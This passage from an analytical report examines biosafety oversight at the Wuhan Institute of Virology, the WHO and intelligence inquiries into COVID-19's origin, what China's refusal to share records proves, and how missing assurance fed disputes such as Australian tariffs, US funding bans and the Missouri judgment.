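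In 2016 NIH added a condition for experiments with hybrid coronaviruses, made by combining parts of different viruses. If a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the virus it was based on, the researchers had to stop and tell NIAID. NIH relied on the researchers to measure the growth and report it. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported an experiment in which mice became sicker with a hybrid virus than with the original. EcoHealth replied that it had described the experiment in its report of April 2018. The dispute shows that a written limit did not ensure that NIH noticed when an experiment might have crossed it.

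From Washington, the funder could read papers and progress reports, compare genetic sequences with public databases and examine EcoHealth's accounts. It could not see unreported experiments or whether staff did risky steps inside a safety cabinet. At a Senate hearing in May 2021, a senator asked Anthony Fauci, then director of NIAID, how he knew that the Wuhan institute had not lied about its work. Fauci answered that NIH had seen the results of the experiments it funded and that its Chinese grantees were competent and trustworthy, according to a press summary released by ODNI (2026). Results can show that an experiment worked, but they give little evidence of whether anyone was exposed to the virus during it.

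The right to see records also proved hard to use. The US health department's inspector general found in January 2023 that NIH had not monitored EcoHealth effectively, and that EcoHealth could not get scientific records from the Wuhan Institute of Virology when NIH asked for them. The department later barred the institute from US funding for ten years for withholding the records, but this did not produce them. The grants might have worked better as assurance if NIH had asked for laboratory notebooks and safety records every year, while the institute still had a reason to satisfy its funder.

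### Where the coronavirus work took place

Shi told the journal *Science* in July 2020 that her group did its coronavirus research at BSL-2 and BSL-3. She added that after the BSL-4 laboratory opened, staff had practised there with low-risk coronaviruses. U.S. Right to Know reports that the institute's biosafety committee allowed work with bat coronaviruses at BSL-2 unless it involved animals. The table combines these accounts with the embassy's.

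| Work | Containment level |
|---|---|
| Ebola, Nipah and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever viruses | BSL-4, with permission, though the institute could not import Ebola virus |
| The SARS virus that infects people | Generally BSL-3 in China; the institute could not use its BSL-4 laboratory for this in January 2018 |
| Bat coronaviruses in animals | BSL-3 |
| Other work with bat coronaviruses | BSL-2 allowed |

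Working with bat samples at BSL-2 has some justification. Most samples contain only fragments of genetic material, and Shi said that in 15 years her group had grown only three SARS-related bat viruses in culture. Nobody had shown that these viruses made people ill, so they could fall into a lower risk group than SARS.

The case for BSL-2 is weaker for live viruses that can enter human cells. The institute's research, described in the embassy's cable, had found that several bat coronaviruses could attach to ACE2, the protein on human cells that the SARS virus uses. BSL-2 does not require the airlock and filtered exhaust of BSL-3, and a worker could go home with a mild infection without knowing it.

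Scientists outside China recognised this problem. In 2018 EcoHealth, the institute and US partners asked DARPA, a Pentagon research agency, to fund a project called DEFUSE that included engineering bat coronaviruses. A draft described using BSL-2 as "highly cost-effective", according to the French campaign site Inf'OGM. Ralph Baric, an American coronavirus researcher working on the proposal, commented that US researchers would "likely freak out". DARPA rejected the proposal, and there is no public proof that anyone did the work. The draft still shows that collaborators disagreed over the right containment level before the pandemic, though other governments were not party to that exchange.

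At least one scientist changed his view after learning that the institute had handled SARS-like bat viruses outside its BSL-4 laboratory. When Ian Lipkin, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, heard the contents of the embassy cable in 2020, he saw no evidence of a deliberate or accidental release, NDTV reported. In May 2021, after learning that the institute had done this work at BSL-2, he told the journalist Donald McNeil that it should not have happened and that his view had changed.

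An inspection of the BSL-4 suite alone would have missed nearly all of this. Inspectors might have recommended more training, as Chen did, and left without seeing a room where staff grew bat coronaviruses. The main campus was about an hour's drive away when Chen visited, although Laske and Massey describe a walkway between the BSL-4 laboratory and a BSL-3 laboratory for coronaviruses. A scheme covering every BSL-3 laboratory in the world would still have missed the work done at BSL-2.

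A better check would have started with the records of the committee that assigned containment levels. Its minutes and risk assessments should show which viruses it approved for BSL-2 and why. An auditor using ISO 35001 could ask for these documents for the whole institute, though China and the United States might have disagreed about whether the committee's reasons were sound.

### The institute's own account

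The institute denies that the virus came from its laboratories. Its director, Wang Yanyi, said in May 2020 that it first received a sample on 30 December 2019 and had never encountered the virus before then. According to the state newspaper China Daily, in February the institute had already rejected claims of an escape.

Shi told *Scientific American* that when she learned a new coronavirus was spreading in Wuhan, she checked her laboratory's records for mistakes, especially in the disposal of samples, and compared the virus's genetic sequence with those her team had collected from bats. None matched. Laske and Massey quote her as saying that she "had not slept a wink for days". She took the possibility of an accident seriously enough to look for one, and her account is consistent with a careful scientist finding nothing wrong. But she was checking her own laboratory, and foreign governments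 had no access to the records she used.

The institute's staff also openly acknowledged some weaknesses before the pandemic. Yuan Zhiming, a senior scientist there, wrote in 2019 that most Chinese laboratories lacked specialist biosafety managers, which made hazards harder to find and reduce. U.S. Right to Know treats this as support for the embassy's concerns. It partly supports them, but Yuan was describing laboratories across China and arguing for improvements.

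### Judgements made after the outbreak

Few public warnings from before 2020 mentioned Wuhan by name. One came from the biosafety consultant Tim Trevan, who told *Nature* in 2017 that he worried about a leak from the new laboratory. According to Chinascope's summary, he reasoned that safety depends on people feeling free to speak and share information. His concern was about China's political system in general, and he had no report of a fault in the laboratory. In 2021 The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, reported an investigator's claim that France had warned the United States about the laboratory in 2015. A document from 2015 would be much stronger evidence than a recollection published after the pandemic began.

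US government analysts looked at the institute again after the virus had spread. In May 2020 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research centre, judged that all the conditions for an accidental release of a modified coronavirus had existed there in mid-to-late 2019, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*. These conditions included access to related viruses, the ability to modify them and biosafety failures. The analysts gave equal weight to the escape of a modified virus, the escape of a natural virus and an infection in nature. They assessed whether an accident was possible and did not claim to have found one.

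Four reports by Republicans in Congress concluded that the virus probably escaped from the institute. They came from Senators Richard Burr and Marco Rubio and Representatives Michael McCaul and Mike Turner. Burr's Republican staff wrote his report, though U.S. Right to Know attributes it to the Senate health committee. Turner's report also suggested a link to a Chinese biological weapons programme, but US intelligence agencies agree that the virus was not developed as a weapon.

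The lists of accident signs in this literature need careful reading. In *A Critical Review of COVID-19 Origins* (2024), Robert Kadlec, a health official in the first Trump administration who later worked on Burr's inquiry, argues that the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. He points to a November 2019 notice seeking an incinerator for exhaust air at the institute, and to a December patent application about a corroded filter on a cabinet for moving animals. A laboratory might order such equipment after an accident or as part of normal upkeep. Kadlec's first version put an air-system renovation contract at $55.1 million, which he later corrected to $550,000. Maintenance logs from the time could show why the institute wanted the equipment, but other governments had never arranged to see them.

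ODNI released the two embassy cables again in June 2026, along with other records. ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) said research at the institute was "widely viewed" as the source of a leak. Çebi Demir (2026) reported at the time, in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*, that US intelligence agencies had reached no definitive conclusion.

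## The search for the origin of COVID-19

An investigation after an accident can give outsiders some of the assurance they lacked beforehand. Investigators visit the site, test samples, read the records and question staff, then report what went wrong or why they believe the laboratory was not at fault. This worked at Pirbright in 2007, where the virus was a known vaccine strain and British investigators could examine the drains. In Wuhan the virus was new, so identifying it did not reveal its source, and the foreign experts saw only what the Chinese government agreed to show them.

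Nearly seven years after the first known cases, nobody has established how the pandemic began. The two main explanations are a natural infection, in which someone caught the virus from an animal, and a research-related accident, in which a scientist caught it in a laboratory or while collecting samples.

### The terms of the joint study

In May 2020 the World Health Assembly asked the WHO to help identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus, meaning the animal it came from. This wording assumed a natural origin. The WHO could not investigate in China without the government's consent, so the two sides negotiated terms of reference. The final draft, WHO (2020), is dated 31 July 2020 and describes a two-phase investigation.

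In Phase 1, researchers would look for earlier cases in Wuhan's hospital records, death registers and stored blood. They would interview the first patients and trace the animals and food sold at the Huanan Seafood Market, where many of those patients had worked or shopped. Phase 2 would consist of longer studies in China or elsewhere, depending on the Phase 1 results. The two sides agreed not to exclude any hypothesis, but they did not list a laboratory audit among the studies. They mentioned laboratory workers only as one of several groups whose stored blood researchers might test.

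The terms also gave China a say in who would investigate. According to the joint team's report (WHO, 2021), the WHO sent China a list of ten foreign experts on 30 September, and China replied on 15 October that it had no objection. The experts reached Wuhan in January 2021, a year after the authorities closed and disinfected the market.

### Four weeks in Wuhan

The joint team had 17 Chinese members and 17 international ones. The international members were the ten outside experts and seven people from the WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health. Peter Ben Embarek of the WHO and Liang Wannian, a Chinese professor, co-led the team, and the two sides had to agree on the conclusions.

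The study lasted 28 days. The foreign members spent the first 14 in quarantine and worked by video. For the other 14 they remained under health monitoring, and their hosts arranged every visit and interview in advance. Chinese researchers had already done most of the Phase 1 studies, so the foreign members mainly reviewed results and asked for further analysis.

Staff at 233 health institutions in Wuhan went through 76,253 records of respiratory illness from October and November 2019. They found 92 possible COVID-19 cases, and later tests and clinical reviews ruled out all of them. But the reviewers used a strict definition that included particular changes on lung scans, so they would have missed milder cases.

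The team spent much less time on laboratories. Thirteen of the experts visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology for three and a half hours on 3 February, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO China Team Visits Lab at Centre of Conspiracies*. By comparison, the WHO's smallpox inspectors spent five days at the CDC in 2017. The Wuhan staff assured the visitors that they followed the correct procedures, and the team did not physically inspect the institute. Team members said their study did not focus on possible mishandling of a virus, The Washington Times (2021) reported.

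The team had planned to look at some relevant records. Its workplan, published in the report's annexes (WHO, 2021), lists sickness-absence data for high-risk groups such as laboratory staff, "where such data are available", and databases of the viruses held by China's research programme on SARS-like coronaviruses, with a note that existing databases were already public.

At the end of the visit, the team ranked four ways in which the virus could have reached people.

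| Pathway | Joint team's rating | Further studies proposed |
|---|---|---|
| From bats or another reservoir through a second animal species | Likely to very likely | Yes |
| Directly from a reservoir animal | Possible to likely | Yes |
| On frozen or other food | Possible | Yes |
| Through a laboratory incident | Extremely unlikely | No |

The ratings were the members' opinions on a five-point scale that they themselves called arbitrary. They argued against a laboratory incident on the grounds that no laboratory had a record of a closely related virus before December 2019. The three relevant laboratories in Wuhan also had well-managed BSL-3 or BSL-4 facilities and reported no suspicious illness or positive antibody tests among their staff. Nearly all of this information came from the laboratories, and the good condition of a BSL-3 suite is weak evidence about the institute's bat coronavirus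 work at BSL-2.

The laboratory rating looks stranger when compared with the rating for frozen food. The team wrote that infection from frozen goods would have been "extraordinary" in 2019, when the virus was not circulating widely, but still rated it possible. It accepted that laboratory accidents happen and had seen no records that could exclude one, yet it rated an accident two steps lower than infection from frozen goods.

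Ben Embarek gave a partial explanation in August 2021, when he told Danish television that his Chinese counterparts had resisted any mention of a laboratory accident and agreed to include it only if the report recommended no specific studies of it.

### The second phase

Ben Embarek announced the "extremely unlikely" rating at a joint briefing in Wuhan on 9 February, according to Fortune's *The WHO rejects lab theory as it searches for the origin* (2021). When the full report came out on 30 March, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that its assessment of a laboratory leak had not been extensive enough and that "all hypotheses remain on the table" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2021). He also asked for quicker and fuller data sharing. More than a dozen governments, including those of the United States, Japan and Britain, criticised the study in a joint statement (Fortune,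 2021).

China's foreign ministry replied that the team had received full access to the institute's staff, research and working practices. The two sides seem to have meant different things by access. The visitors could question the scientists they met but did not examine records that would have let them check the answers.

On 16 July 2021 Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of laboratories and research institutes in the area where the first cases appeared. Six days later Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan, saying it showed disrespect for common sense and arrogance towards science. He objected in particular to its treating a breach of laboratory rules by China as a hypothesis worth investigating. Chinese officials argued that the joint study had already dealt with the laboratory and that the search should move to other countries.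 China could therefore use the joint team's rating as a reason to refuse the audits that could have tested it.

### The advisory group's requests

The WHO then set up a permanent panel, the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). Its 27 members came from different countries, served in a personal capacity, and had no power to demand evidence. In its preliminary report of June 2022, the group recommended investigating the Wuhan laboratories as well as doing more work on animals.

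The group published its main findings in June 2025, after meeting 52 times. In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the group wrote that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but it could not say where, when or how people first caught the virus. It could neither confirm nor rule out a laboratory accident. It had received no original raw data from any source.

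| What the WHO asked for | From whom | Result by June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 508 viral sequences from patients in January and February 2020 | China | Not released |
| Species, numbers and sources of animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and tests at the farms that supplied them | China | Not provided |
| Staff health records, audits, safety documents and interviews at Wuhan laboratories | China | Refused |
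| Evidence behind government assessments of a laboratory leak | United States and Germany | US material not provided; Germany said its report was still in preparation |

China had cooperated in other ways. It published the first full viral genome on 11 January 2020. As the joint study had recommended, Chinese scientists also tested 43,850 blood samples that donors in Wuhan had given before the outbreak, and found no antibodies to the virus. But Chinese researchers who collected swabs from the market in January 2020 took until 2023 to release the genetic data that showed which animals had been there.

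The group was also divided. Three members, from institutions in China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be named as authors. A fourth, Carlos Morel, made the same request and resigned two weeks before publication. Maria Guzman of Cuba stayed on as an author but disagreed with evaluating the possibility of a laboratory accident at all.

According to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025), China's National Health Commission rejected part of the assessment, complained of "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", and said that none of the conclusions contradicted the joint study. But the joint study had called a laboratory accident extremely unlikely, while the group said it lacked the information to assess one. IPS (2025) reported that critics on the other side complained that the group had added almost nothing to independent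 investigators' findings. In a later *Nature* article, reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the 27 original members restated their findings.

### Evidence for an animal origin

Coronaviruses have passed from animals to people before. The first SARS virus came from bats through civets and possibly raccoon dogs, and the MERS virus reached people through camels. Traders at the Huanan market sold 38 species of live animal between May 2017 and November 2019. The species included raccoon dogs, civets and mink, all of which can catch the COVID-19 virus.

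The early cases also clustered around the market. Joint team members learned that about a third of the 174 known patients who fell ill in December 2019 had a link to the market. Many of the others lived nearby, and the cluster remains when researchers leave out everyone with a known link. Such a cluster would be surprising if the virus had started to spread elsewhere in the city.

Inside the market, 73 of 923 swabs from stalls, drains and equipment tested positive. Crits-Christoph and colleagues found genetic traces of raccoon dogs and other susceptible animals at stalls where swabs also contained the virus. The advisory group reviewed their work and considers this finding the most compelling evidence of a possible infection from an animal.

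Viral genomes show that two slightly different lineages, A and B, were spreading among people early on, and the market swabs contained both. Pekar and colleagues estimate that lineage B first infected people around 18 November 2019 and that lineage A followed days or weeks later in a separate introduction. Two introductions within weeks are easier to explain by many infected animals at a market than by one laboratory accident. But a single introduction could have produced both lineages if one evolved into the other in people whose infections doctors missed.

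The main problem is that nobody has found an infected animal. Chinese officials tested 457 animals from in and around the market, and all were negative. After the first SARS outbreak, investigators found the virus in 14 of 18 animals tested at a market in Guangdong. The swabs do not show whether an animal or a person was infected first, because an infected trader could have left virus at the stalls where the animals were kept.

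The negative tests are limited evidence because the species listed among the 457 include rats, cats, rabbits and hedgehogs but not raccoon dogs, and because traders or officials had probably removed many of the live animals before sampling began. China has published no results from the farms that supplied the market. Even those results might not have settled the matter, because in 2004 Chinese researchers took 1,107 samples at civet farms that supplied the Guangdong market, and none contained the SARS virus.

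Case-finding may also have exaggerated the market's role. Under the first case definition, doctors could count some patients as suspected cases because they had a link to the market, while similar patients without one had to meet an extra clinical criterion. Clinics near the market may also have supplied more data. These biases would explain part of the cluster, but they less easily explain the two lineages or the animal traces.

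### Evidence for a research-related accident

The argument for an accident starts with the location. Wuhan is more than 1,000 kilometres from the caves in Yunnan where scientists had found similar bat viruses, but the Wuhan Institute of Virology had spent years collecting and studying them. Its freezers held the sample containing RaTG13, the closest known relative of the COVID-19 virus when the pandemic began. Its staff did some coronavirus research at BSL-2, and laboratory workers in Beijing had caught SARS in 2004. Another laboratory, run by Wuhan's disease control centre, moved to a site near the market on 2 December 2019, although it reported no accident during the move and said it had no coronaviruses in storage.

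Supporters also point to the furin cleavage site, a short section of the virus's spike protein that helps it infect human cells. It comes from 12 extra letters of genetic code that no known close relative of the virus has. Scientists have been inserting such sites into coronaviruses since 2006, and the rejected DEFUSE proposal included such work.

The State Department said in January 2021 that several of the institute's researchers had fallen ill in autumn 2019 with symptoms consistent with either COVID-19 or a seasonal illness. The joint team accepted the laboratories' account that there had been no suspicious illnesses. US intelligence agencies judged in 2023 that the reported symptoms did not favor either explanation. The health and absence records that the WHO requested might have resolved this.

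However, nobody has shown that any laboratory had the COVID-19 virus, or one close enough to become it, before the outbreak. The bat virus RaTG13 is about 96% identical to the COVID-19 virus, but the genome has about 30,000 letters, so the two differ at nearly 1,200 of them. BANAL-52, a bat virus that scientists later found in Laos, is 96.8% identical, which leaves about 960 differences. The joint team estimated that several decades of evolution separate such bat viruses from the pandemic virus, so an escape of RaTG13 could not have started the pandemic.

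The furin site is weaker evidence of engineering than it first appears. Other coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS, acquired similar sites naturally, and the advisory group thinks SARS-CoV-2 could have done so too. The group found no scientific support for deliberate engineering, though it accepted that biological data do not rule it out.

The accident hypothesis also includes cases without engineering, such as a researcher catching a natural virus from a bat in a cave or from a sample that colleagues had not yet sequenced. The genome would look just as it would after an ordinary infection from an animal. Investigators could tell such an accident from an ordinary infection only with evidence such as sampling logs, freezer inventories and staff blood tests.

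This makes it hard to compare the two hypotheses fairly. Scientists outside China could analyse the market swabs and early genomes because Chinese researchers eventually released some of them, but most of the evidence that could confirm an accident would be in the institute's files. So the lack of published evidence for an accident counts against it, but less than it would if outsiders had searched those files. Withheld animal records could also have strengthened the case for the market.

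### What the intelligence agencies concluded

US intelligence agencies attach a level of confidence to their judgements. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or of doubtful reliability, and moderate confidence means that it is credible but not sufficiently corroborated. Confidence is separate from probability, so an agency can think an accident more likely than not while having little trust in the evidence for it.

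| Agency | Most likely origin | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies (2023) | Infected animal | Low |
| FBI (2023) | Laboratory-associated incident | Moderate |
| Department of Energy (2023) | Laboratory-associated incident | Low |
| CIA (January 2025) | Research-related origin | Low |
| One other agency (2023) | Undecided | None stated |

The CIA, undecided in 2023, changed its position in January 2025, but it announced no new evidence and said that both explanations remained plausible. Almost all the agencies agreed that nobody had genetically engineered the virus. They had found no direct evidence of a biosafety incident at a Wuhan laboratory before the pandemic. Counting the agencies on each side like votes would be a mistake, because they share much of their information and reached their views for different reasons.

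In March 2025 the German newspapers *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that in 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the probability of a laboratory accident at 80–95%. The reports gave no confidence level for that estimate, so the high probability does not by itself show more certainty than the American judgements. The German government has not published the assessment.

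The advisory group's chair, Marietjie Venter, described the intelligence reports she had seen as speculative and influenced by politics, Health Policy Watch reported. Her group could not examine the evidence behind them. Tedros said that the WHO had asked for other governments' intelligence reports but had received neither the reports nor their underlying data, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. Intelligence services have good reasons to protect their sources, but outsiders had to take the American and German conclusions on trust, much as they did the institute's.

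### Two official versions in April 2025

On 18 April 2025 the White House replaced two government websites on COVID-19 testing and treatment with a page titled "Lab Leak". The page presents an accident in Wuhan as the true origin, although the CIA had reached that view with low confidence less than three months earlier. Much of the page comes from a December 2024 report by the Republican majority on a House subcommittee. The advisory group said that report contained no new evidence.

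Two of the page's arguments are doubtful. The first is that the virus has a feature not found in nature, but furin sites occur naturally in other coronaviruses. The second is that all human cases come from a single introduction, which conflicts with the analysis by Pekar and colleagues. The page also argues that evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now. That argument would be more persuasive if China had published test results from the farms.

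Later that month China's State Council issued a white paper in which the government said that China's part of the search was complete and suggested that the virus had reached Wuhan on frozen goods from abroad. The advisory group disagreed on both points and noted that the paper cited no new evidence. Chinese inspectors had tested more than 55 million samples from the frozen-goods trade between July 2020 and July 2021 and found 1,455 positives, or about one in 38,000. If contamination was that rare during a pandemic, it is unlikely to explain the first cases.

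The records ODNI released in June 2026 did not settle the question either. WHO (2025) describes the search as unfinished and says that all hypotheses must stay open, the position Tedros took in March 2021.

### What a refusal proves

Many people conclude from China's refusal that its records must show an accident. Science-Based Medicine, an American blog that favours a natural origin, suggests that the question of what China is hiding is one reason some intelligence officials still suspect a leak. Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

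1. The Chinese authorities hold records that would show whether an accident happened.
2. If there was no accident, the records would clear the institute.
3. A government that could clear itself would release the records.
4. China has refused to release them.
5. Therefore the records probably show an accident.

The first premise is only partly true. The institute should have inventories, health records and safety reports, but nobody would have written down an infection too mild to notice. The Chinese government may not know the answer itself. US intelligence agencies suggested in 2021 that the government behaved as it did partly because it was unsure where an investigation could lead.

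The second premise relies heavily on the records. An inventory without the virus would reassure some readers, but others would say that someone had deleted the entry. The files might also make an institute that did not cause the pandemic look badly run, since they could contain minor accidents or approvals for work at BSL-2 that foreign experts would consider reckless.

The third premise is the weakest. A government might refuse because it objects to foreign inspectors on principle, fears setting a precedent, wants to protect military or commercial secrets, or does not want to appear to give in to a rival's accusations. Officials may also fear punishment at home for unrelated failings. Governments have been secretive both when they had a laboratory accident to hide and when they did not. In 2003 Chinese officials concealed SARS cases in Beijing from the WHO, although that virus had come from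 animals. After a leak from a military laboratory caused a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, the Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat and kept outside investigators away for years.

The fourth premise is true of the laboratory audits, but China also withheld records about the market. Whether the pandemic began with an animal there or in a laboratory, the records from the other place would not show its origin, so China is almost certainly withholding at least one set of records that would not reveal how the pandemic began. It may have other reasons to withhold the market records, since wild animals were sold there illegally and local officials had failed to stop it.

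Refusal is still evidence of an accident, but it is weaker evidence the more often a government with no accident to hide would also refuse. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an observer initially puts the chance of an accident at 25% and thinks a government hiding one would refuse 95% of the time. If *r* is the chance that a government with no accident to hide would refuse, the observer's estimate after a refusal is (0.25 × 0.95) / (0.25 × 0.95 + 0.75 × *r*).

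| Chance that a government with no accident to hide refuses (*r*) | Estimated chance of an accident after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 90% | 26% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 10% | 76% |

China's secrecy about the market, and about SARS in 2003, suggests that *r* is high and that the right answer is nearer the first row than the last. If officials do not know whether there was an accident, their refusal is even weaker evidence of one, because they would behave much the same whether or not one had happened.

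Those who draw the stronger conclusion can reasonably reply that China could have let a few neutral experts read the staff health records and freezer inventories in private, without publishing them or opening the laboratories to a rival. This would have been much less intrusive than a full audit, and the suspicion was doing China serious harm. Its failure to offer even this should raise an observer's estimate somewhat, but it is hard to say by how much, because few governments have faced a comparable demand and the usual motives for secrecy all remain even when the experts are neutral.

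Courts sometimes let a jury assume that missing evidence would have hurt the side that withheld it, but generally only when that side had a duty to keep or produce the evidence. China had a duty to share public health information under the International Health Regulations, but no treaty obliged it to open a laboratory's files to inspectors. Nobody outside the country had copies from 2019, so even if China released everything, a sceptic could still question whether the files were the originals.

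## Did missing assurance cause the lasting conflict?

An unsettled question about a disease does not have to become a conflict between states. Historians still disagree about where the 1918 influenza began, and no government holds it against another. The dispute over COVID-19 has brought tariffs, funding bans and court judgments. One explanation is that other governments had no trusted evidence about the Wuhan laboratories. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

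1. Outsiders had specific reasons to doubt that all the work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology was safe.
2. No check existed that those outsiders trusted.
3. Because of this, nobody could settle the doubt after the outbreak.
4. Governments acted on the doubt for years.
5. Therefore the missing assurance caused the lasting conflict.

The embassy cables and the use of BSL-2 for bat coronaviruses support the first premise. The second is true because no international body inspected the institute. The third is less certain, because China could have opened its records after the outbreak even though nobody had inspected the laboratories before it. The fourth depends on what governments did and why.

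Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if better assurance would have made the conflict shorter or milder. Nobody can test this directly, but other suspected laboratory accidents allow a rough comparison.

### Australia's call for an inquiry

On 19 April 2020 Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, called for an independent inquiry into how the pandemic began. Prime Minister Scott Morrison then suggested giving international health investigators powers like those of weapons inspectors. Within days the Chinese ambassador in Canberra warned that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian beef and wine. In May China put duties of about 80% on Australian barley, and over the following year it restricted imports of wine, coal, beef and other goods. China gave technical reasons for these measures, such as unfairly low prices. *The Origin of COVID-19 and Preventing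 the Next Pandemic* (Moodie and Evans, 2021) describes China's response as "threats and economic retaliation".

Suspicion of a laboratory played little part in this quarrel. Morrison said at the time that he had seen nothing to suggest the virus came from one and thought a wildlife market more likely. Relations were already poor, partly because Australia had excluded the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network in 2018. The inquiry was only one of 14 grievances on a list that Chinese diplomats gave Australian journalists in November 2020.

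China removed the barley duties in August 2023 and the wine duties in March 2024, after Australians had elected a new government that criticised China less publicly. In the meantime, nobody had learned anything decisive about the Wuhan laboratories or received any assurance about them. This part of the conflict had not started with an accusation against a laboratory either.

### Fort Detrick

Chinese officials responded to suspicion of the Wuhan institute by pointing to Fort Detrick, a base in Maryland that houses the US Army's main infectious disease laboratory. In March 2020 Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, wrote on Twitter that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, where American soldiers had competed in a sports tournament the previous October. In August 2021 China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva asked the WHO to investigate Fort Detrick and the University of North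 Carolina, where Ralph Baric studies coronaviruses. Chinese officials have published no evidence that either place had the virus before the outbreak.

The accusation drew on a real event. In July 2019 the CDC ordered the Army laboratory to stop work with the most dangerous pathogens, because its system for decontaminating wastewater was inadequate and staff had not always followed procedures. The CDC let some work resume that November and the rest the following spring. It withheld some details of its findings, citing national security.

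Inspectors who did not answer to the laboratory found faults and stopped the work until the Army fixed them, so the inspection succeeded as a safety measure. But it did nothing to reassure China. Chinese officials treated the shutdown as a reason for suspicion, and the details missing from the inspection report made that suspicion harder to answer. More inspection can therefore increase suspicion, at least when the inspectors belong to the same government as the laboratory and keep part of their report secret.

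The laboratory had faced a similar accusation in the 1980s, when Soviet intelligence officers spread a story that American scientists had created HIV at Fort Detrick. Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, acknowledged the campaign in 1992. The officers behind it had no real doubts about the laboratory that an inspection could have resolved.

### US research funding

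American decisions about research funding followed more directly from doubt about Wuhan. NIH cancelled EcoHealth Alliance's bat coronavirus grant in April 2020, a week after a reporter asked President Trump about it. In July NIH offered to restore the grant on several conditions, including that EcoHealth arrange for an outside team to inspect the Wuhan institute's laboratories and records and find out whether staff had held the virus before December 2019. EcoHealth had no means of arranging such an inspection, which the WHO could not get either.

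The ten-year funding ban that followed in September 2023 over the withheld records is the clearest example of a government imposing a penalty because it lacked evidence about a laboratory.

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. It told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", which include China, and in any other country whose oversight does not meet US standards. A laboratory in most countries can therefore keep its funding if its government shows that oversight is adequate, but while the order stands, no evidence of competence would restore a Chinese laboratory's funding.

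### The Missouri judgment

The state of Missouri sued China, the Wuhan institute and seven other defendants in April 2020. It accused them of, among other things, carrying out an "abnormally dangerous activity" and allowing the virus to spread. The courts dismissed these claims because US law protects foreign states from most lawsuits. They allowed the claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, because the law makes an exception for commercial activity.

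No defendant appeared in court, so the judge accepted Missouri's uncontradicted evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum and Judgment* (2025) awarded the state $24,488,825,457. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit*, the judge took $8.04 billion in tax revenue that Missouri had lost or would lose by 2051, added about $123 million in extra spending on protective equipment, and tripled the total, as competition law allows.

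The judge did not decide how the pandemic began. He noted that federal agencies disagreed, and reasoned that under either explanation China had known more about the virus than it admitted. He could have made the same award even if everyone had agreed that the virus came from a market. *Attorney General Hanaway Advances Toward Securing Missouri’s Historic $24 Billion Judgment*, from the Missouri Attorney General's Office, nevertheless presents the award as a judgment against China for "unleashing and worsening" the pandemic.

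Missouri is unlikely to collect much. Foreign governments' property in the United States has strong legal protection. To seize China's, Missouri would have to show that China used it to hoard masks, which is doubtful according to the Transnational Litigation Blog. Property of the Wuhan institute and its parent academy has weaker protection, but Missouri would first have to find some in the United States.

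Other suits followed. Mississippi won a default judgment of more than $25 billion in November 2025, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025). A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that a Chinese complaint against Missouri in a Wuhan court sought a public apology and the equivalent of $50.5 billion.

The fourth premise is therefore only partly true. The funding bans rest largely on doubt about laboratories, but the Australian tariffs and the Missouri judgment had other grounds.

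### The SARS escapes of 2003 and 2004

The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in three places within about eight months of the end of the 2003 outbreak. In Singapore, a student working on West Nile virus fell ill in late August because the SARS virus had contaminated his samples, and doctors diagnosed SARS in September. The government invited an international panel, including experts from the WHO and the CDC, and the panel's findings were published before the end of September. Garbuglia and colleagues list poor training, poor record-keeping, faulty equipment and problems with air filters among the laboratory's failings.

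In December a scientist at a military institute in Taiwan caught the virus. He had attended a conference in Singapore before his diagnosis, and Singapore quarantined dozens of people who had met him there. Singapore had to deal with the effects of a foreign laboratory's accident, but no lasting quarrel followed.

The third escape, in Beijing in the spring of 2004, was the worst. Researchers at a national virology institute caught SARS, and the infection spread beyond the laboratory. Nine people fell ill, and the mother of one researcher died. Chinese officials announced the outbreak in April and worked with WHO experts, who raised serious concerns about safety at the institute but could not find the exact source. Chinese investigators blamed virus that staff had failed to inactivate properly before using it in an ordinary laboratory. The head of China's disease control agency resigned.

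None of these laboratories had undergone regular international inspection. Missing assurance is therefore not enough to cause a lasting conflict, at least when the authorities admit an accident and let outsiders examine it. The Beijing case shows that the Chinese government could do this, only a year after it had concealed SARS cases from the WHO.

But these accidents were easier to admit. SARS had stopped circulating, so when a laboratory worker caught it, the source was fairly obvious and few people would have believed a denial. Admitting the accidents also carried little risk, because the three escapes made only 11 people ill and killed one.

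### Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, the Soviet city now called Yekaterinburg. The United States suspected a military laboratory and asked for an explanation in 1980. Soviet officials continued to blame contaminated meat, and in 1988 they sent doctors to the United States to present that explanation. Some American scientists found it plausible.

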